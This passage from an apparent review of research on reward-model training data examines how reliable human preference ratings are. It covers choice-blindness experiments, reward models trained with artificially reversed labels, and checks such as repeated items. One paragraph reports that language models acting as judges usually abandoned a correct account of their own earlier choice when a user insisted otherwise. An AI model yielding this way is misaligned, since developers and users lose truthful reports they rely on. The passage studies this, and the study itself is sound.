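More justifications fitted the original choice than the switched one, and nine people who had never objected described the switching in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu argues that noticing a switch without saying so makes no difference to developers, because a rater who doesn't object produces the same false label. This would be true if rating platforms switched people's choices, but they normally store each choice when the rater makes it. Failing to recognize it a moment later doesn't make the stored choice less accurate.

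The experiment is better evidence about the reasons people give. Someone who can fluently defend an answer she rejected may also not know why she chose the other one, so developers should not treat a good explanation as proof of a firm preference. Earlier studies that Wu cites also found that when a switch led people to defend a face they had not chosen, they became more likely to choose it later.

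### What false labels do to a reward model

To measure the effect of false labels, Wu randomly reversed some of the labels on about 160,000 pairs of answers and trained reward models on them. The average gap between the scores of better and worse answers halved when 16% of the labels were reversed for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 33% were reversed for one with 2 billion. But accuracy, the usual test of how often a model ranks two answers correctly, fell little at first, dropping by less than one percentage point in the smaller model when 10% of the labels were reversed.

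Reversing the 30% of labels where the two answers were closest did far more harm than reversing the 30% where they were furthest apart. Human raters are probably also least reliable on close pairs. But Wu reversed the labels artificially, and both models are small compared with the reward models developers use, which typically have 7 billion parameters or more. The larger of Wu's two models withstood more false labels, so the models developers use may withstand even more.

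Using AI judges does not easily solve the problem. Wu also told 15 language models that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine of them almost always detected the error because their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. But when a user simply insisted that the other answer was better, the typical model abandoned its correct account of what it had chosen about nine times in ten.

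### Whether novelty is the cause

Neither Ghafouri and colleagues nor Wu varied how familiar the material was, so their results show that some ratings are unstable, but not whether unfamiliarity is the cause.

Some evidence counts against the idea that unfamiliarity makes ratings less reliable. A reply to "Hello" received the widest range of scores in the published PRISM examples, though few messages are more familiar. Indifference is a more likely explanation, since raters who don't care give the same erratic answers as raters who can't judge.

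The three equivalent pairs in PluriHarms fit slightly better with the idea that novelty matters. Few people gave conflicting scores to the pair about bankers, while many did so for the more technical pairs about apps and reactors. But nearly everyone thought the banking questions were harmless, so their two scores were unlikely to differ much anyway.

People's judgments can be inconsistent even when the material is familiar. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better. If random slips were the only cause, 68% agreement would mean that people pick the answer they prefer about 80% of the time,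 because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. (This ignores pairs that people called a tie the second time.) No group judged strangers' questions for comparison, so we can't tell whether judgments would have been less consistent on unfamiliar questions.

A better test would have nurses and programmers rate answers about medicine and about programming, then rate some of them again a week later. If unfamiliar subjects make ratings less stable, the nurses' ratings should be more consistent on medicine and the programmers' on programming. Differences in how careful the two groups are, or in how hard the two subjects are, could not produce that pattern.

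### Repeats, rewording and order

Ghafouri and colleagues propose that developers build checks into the rating process. The simplest is to show people some items twice, at least 20 items apart and preferably in different sessions, to find scores that don't reflect a stable preference. Developers can also reword an item without changing its meaning to see whether people are reacting to the wording, and reverse the order of two answers to see whether people favor whichever comes first.

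Repeated ratings add little to the cost of a study. In one example from Ghafouri and colleagues, 500 of them add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They suggest a minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per person, but with 20 repeats and a true agreement rate of 68%, a rater's measured rate will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to spot someone who answers at random, but not to rank ordinary raters. Rewording takes more skill than repeating, because the two versions have to mean the same thing to the raters as well as to the researcher.

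All three checks miss raters who misread the criterion the same way every time. If a developer uses "helpful" to mean informative but a rater takes it to mean comforting, her scores will be wrong for the developer's purpose. She will still give the same score on every repeat, in any order, so she will probably pass every check.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in reverse order, no score moved by more than one point. But the raters agreed much less with one another. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they reached 0.61 for similarity of form and only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Each rater may have had a consistent idea of when two texts mean the same thing, but one that differed from the other raters' ideas.

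Ghafouri and colleagues recommend looking for such differences by interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria and testing whether particular items work differently in different groups. Interviews could also reveal a shared misunderstanding of the material, such as a mistaken belief that a certain reactor procedure is routine.

Consistency checks can also penalize raters for learning. A rater who reads about reactors after scoring one prompt, and then scores a similar one differently, will look inconsistent even though her second score is better evidence of her values. Developers could measure how much this matters by having all raters score a request, explaining to a random half what would happen if someone carried it out, and then having everyone score it again.
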